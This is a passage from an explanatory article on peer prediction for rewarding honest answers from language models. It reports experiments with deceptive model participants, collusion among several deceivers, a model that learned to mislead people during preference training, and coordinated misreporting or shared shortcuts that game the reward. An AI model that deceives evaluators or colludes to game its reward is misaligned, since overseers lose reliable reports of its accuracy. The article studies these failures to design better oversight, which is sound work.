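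A small expert was also often better than a large one. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. Whether a witness is honest or lying makes little difference to a juror who can solve the case alone, but it matters more to one who has to rely on the witness. Weak experts also had the advantage when the deceptive participant was the model from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which had learned to mislead people during preference training and not through instructions to lie.

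However, the scores were a poor guide to whether individual answers were correct. The correlation was 0.19 for the best expert, which had 0.5 billion parameters, and −0.16 for the largest, which had 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly reached 0.24. Peer prediction looks most useful when every available judge is much weaker than the model it judges.

### What the guarantees leave out

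Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, a set of expectations about how everyone's answers are related. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic.

Their second theorem covers participants whose expectations differ, but it needs a large and varied pool, and the size depends on how much the expectations vary. With fairly mild disagreement (each of the theorem's two measures of variation equal to 1), four possible answers, an allowance of 0.1 for gains from deception and 95% certainty, their formula gives nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert. The theorem gives only a sufficient size,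 so smaller pools might be enough, but it can't explain why training worked with so few.

In the version in *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), people need to share expectations only before they see what they are judging, though it also assumes a limit on how they revise those expectations. Prelec's method has people predict each other's answers, so the company doesn't need to know their shared prior, but the method requires many respondents.

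Both of Qiu and colleagues' theorems concern a single participant who deceives while the others are honest, so they don't cover collusion. The researchers tested this by varying how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three scored better. The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert, though results were still mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

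Everyone misreporting in the same way can also be an equilibrium. If every rater says "accurate" when they mean "inaccurate" and vice versa, their reports predict each other as well as honest reports would, so they earn the same reward. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that with two possible answers, complete reversal is the only coordinated rule that earns as much as honesty, and every rule in between earns less. They don't expect a model to learn complete reversal, since chat models start out close to honest and would have to pass through the lower-reward rules first. Human raters are no more likely than models to swap the labels by accident.

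A shared shortcut is more likely. Suppose two careful raters are each right 80% of the time, and half of all answers are accurate. They agree 68% of the time, so for a predictor that otherwise knows only the overall split, one rater's verdict raises the average log score for predicting the other's by about 0.07. If both raters instead mark whichever answers are longer than usual as accurate, they always agree and score ln 2 (0.69), about ten times as much, without checking accuracy. The theorems exclude this case because they assume each reporter's only information is their own honest answer.

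The same could happen with friendliness or agreement with the user. Giving the predictor the same cues fixes this. If its inputs already include which answer is longer and the fact that raters like long answers, a verdict based on length adds no information and earns no reward. This is also why the expert in Qiu and colleagues' method should see the user's opinion, and why people are asked about each question separately in Prelec's method.

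### When most reporters are wrong together

Popular misconceptions are harder to handle because they don't require anyone to collude or take a shortcut. Suppose three of four participants sincerely recommend amoxicillin for a cold and the fourth correctly advises against it. The expert starts at 50% for either answer and expects any other participant to agree with the source 80% of the time. A participant who recommends amoxicillin scores 0.47 for each of the two who agree and −0.92 for the one who doesn't, an average of about zero. The correct participant disagrees with all three others and averages −0.92. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer.

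The correct participant could score better by explaining the mistake. The reply "many people believe antibiotics help, but they don't" might make the expert more confident that the others will recommend amoxicillin, which would give the participant a positive score. It is unknown whether a small expert would make that inference.

Qiu and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. The correlation between average peer prediction scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Popular misconceptions could explain the negative correlation, since one would expect them to be most common in general knowledge. The researchers instead suggest that participants' expectations vary more outside the sciences. They didn't test misconceptions separately, so either explanation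 could be right.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of shared errors, although they trained no models. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions, took 25 answers from each, and tried several ways of combining the answers. One was the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that more models give than the models predicted. No method reliably beat a single answer. On a small set of very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other sets, it was right about half the time.

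The rule works only if a knowledgeable minority predicts the majority's mistake, as in the top row of the antibiotics table. These models rarely included such a minority. They were better at predicting what other models would say than at telling what was true, and when several of them got the same mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some of the similarity had nothing to do with knowledge, since some pairs of models agreed well above chance when shown a string of random characters and told to pick A, B, C or D.

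Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think human crowds do better because people have more varied experience and information. That may be true on many questions, but it hardly helps when many people share a misconception, such as that antibiotics treat colds, and peer prediction would reward them for reporting it honestly. Mytsyk and colleagues say their own method has a similar problem, because the reward preserves the error if a model's beliefs are wrong.

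A developer can test how peer prediction treats popular misconceptions before training on its scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. If that set included some of these misconceptions, each endorsed by several participants, the developer could see whether answers that correct a misconception score higher than answers that endorse it. Where they don't, the developer would need checked answers for those questions, and could then use an ordinary scoring rule.
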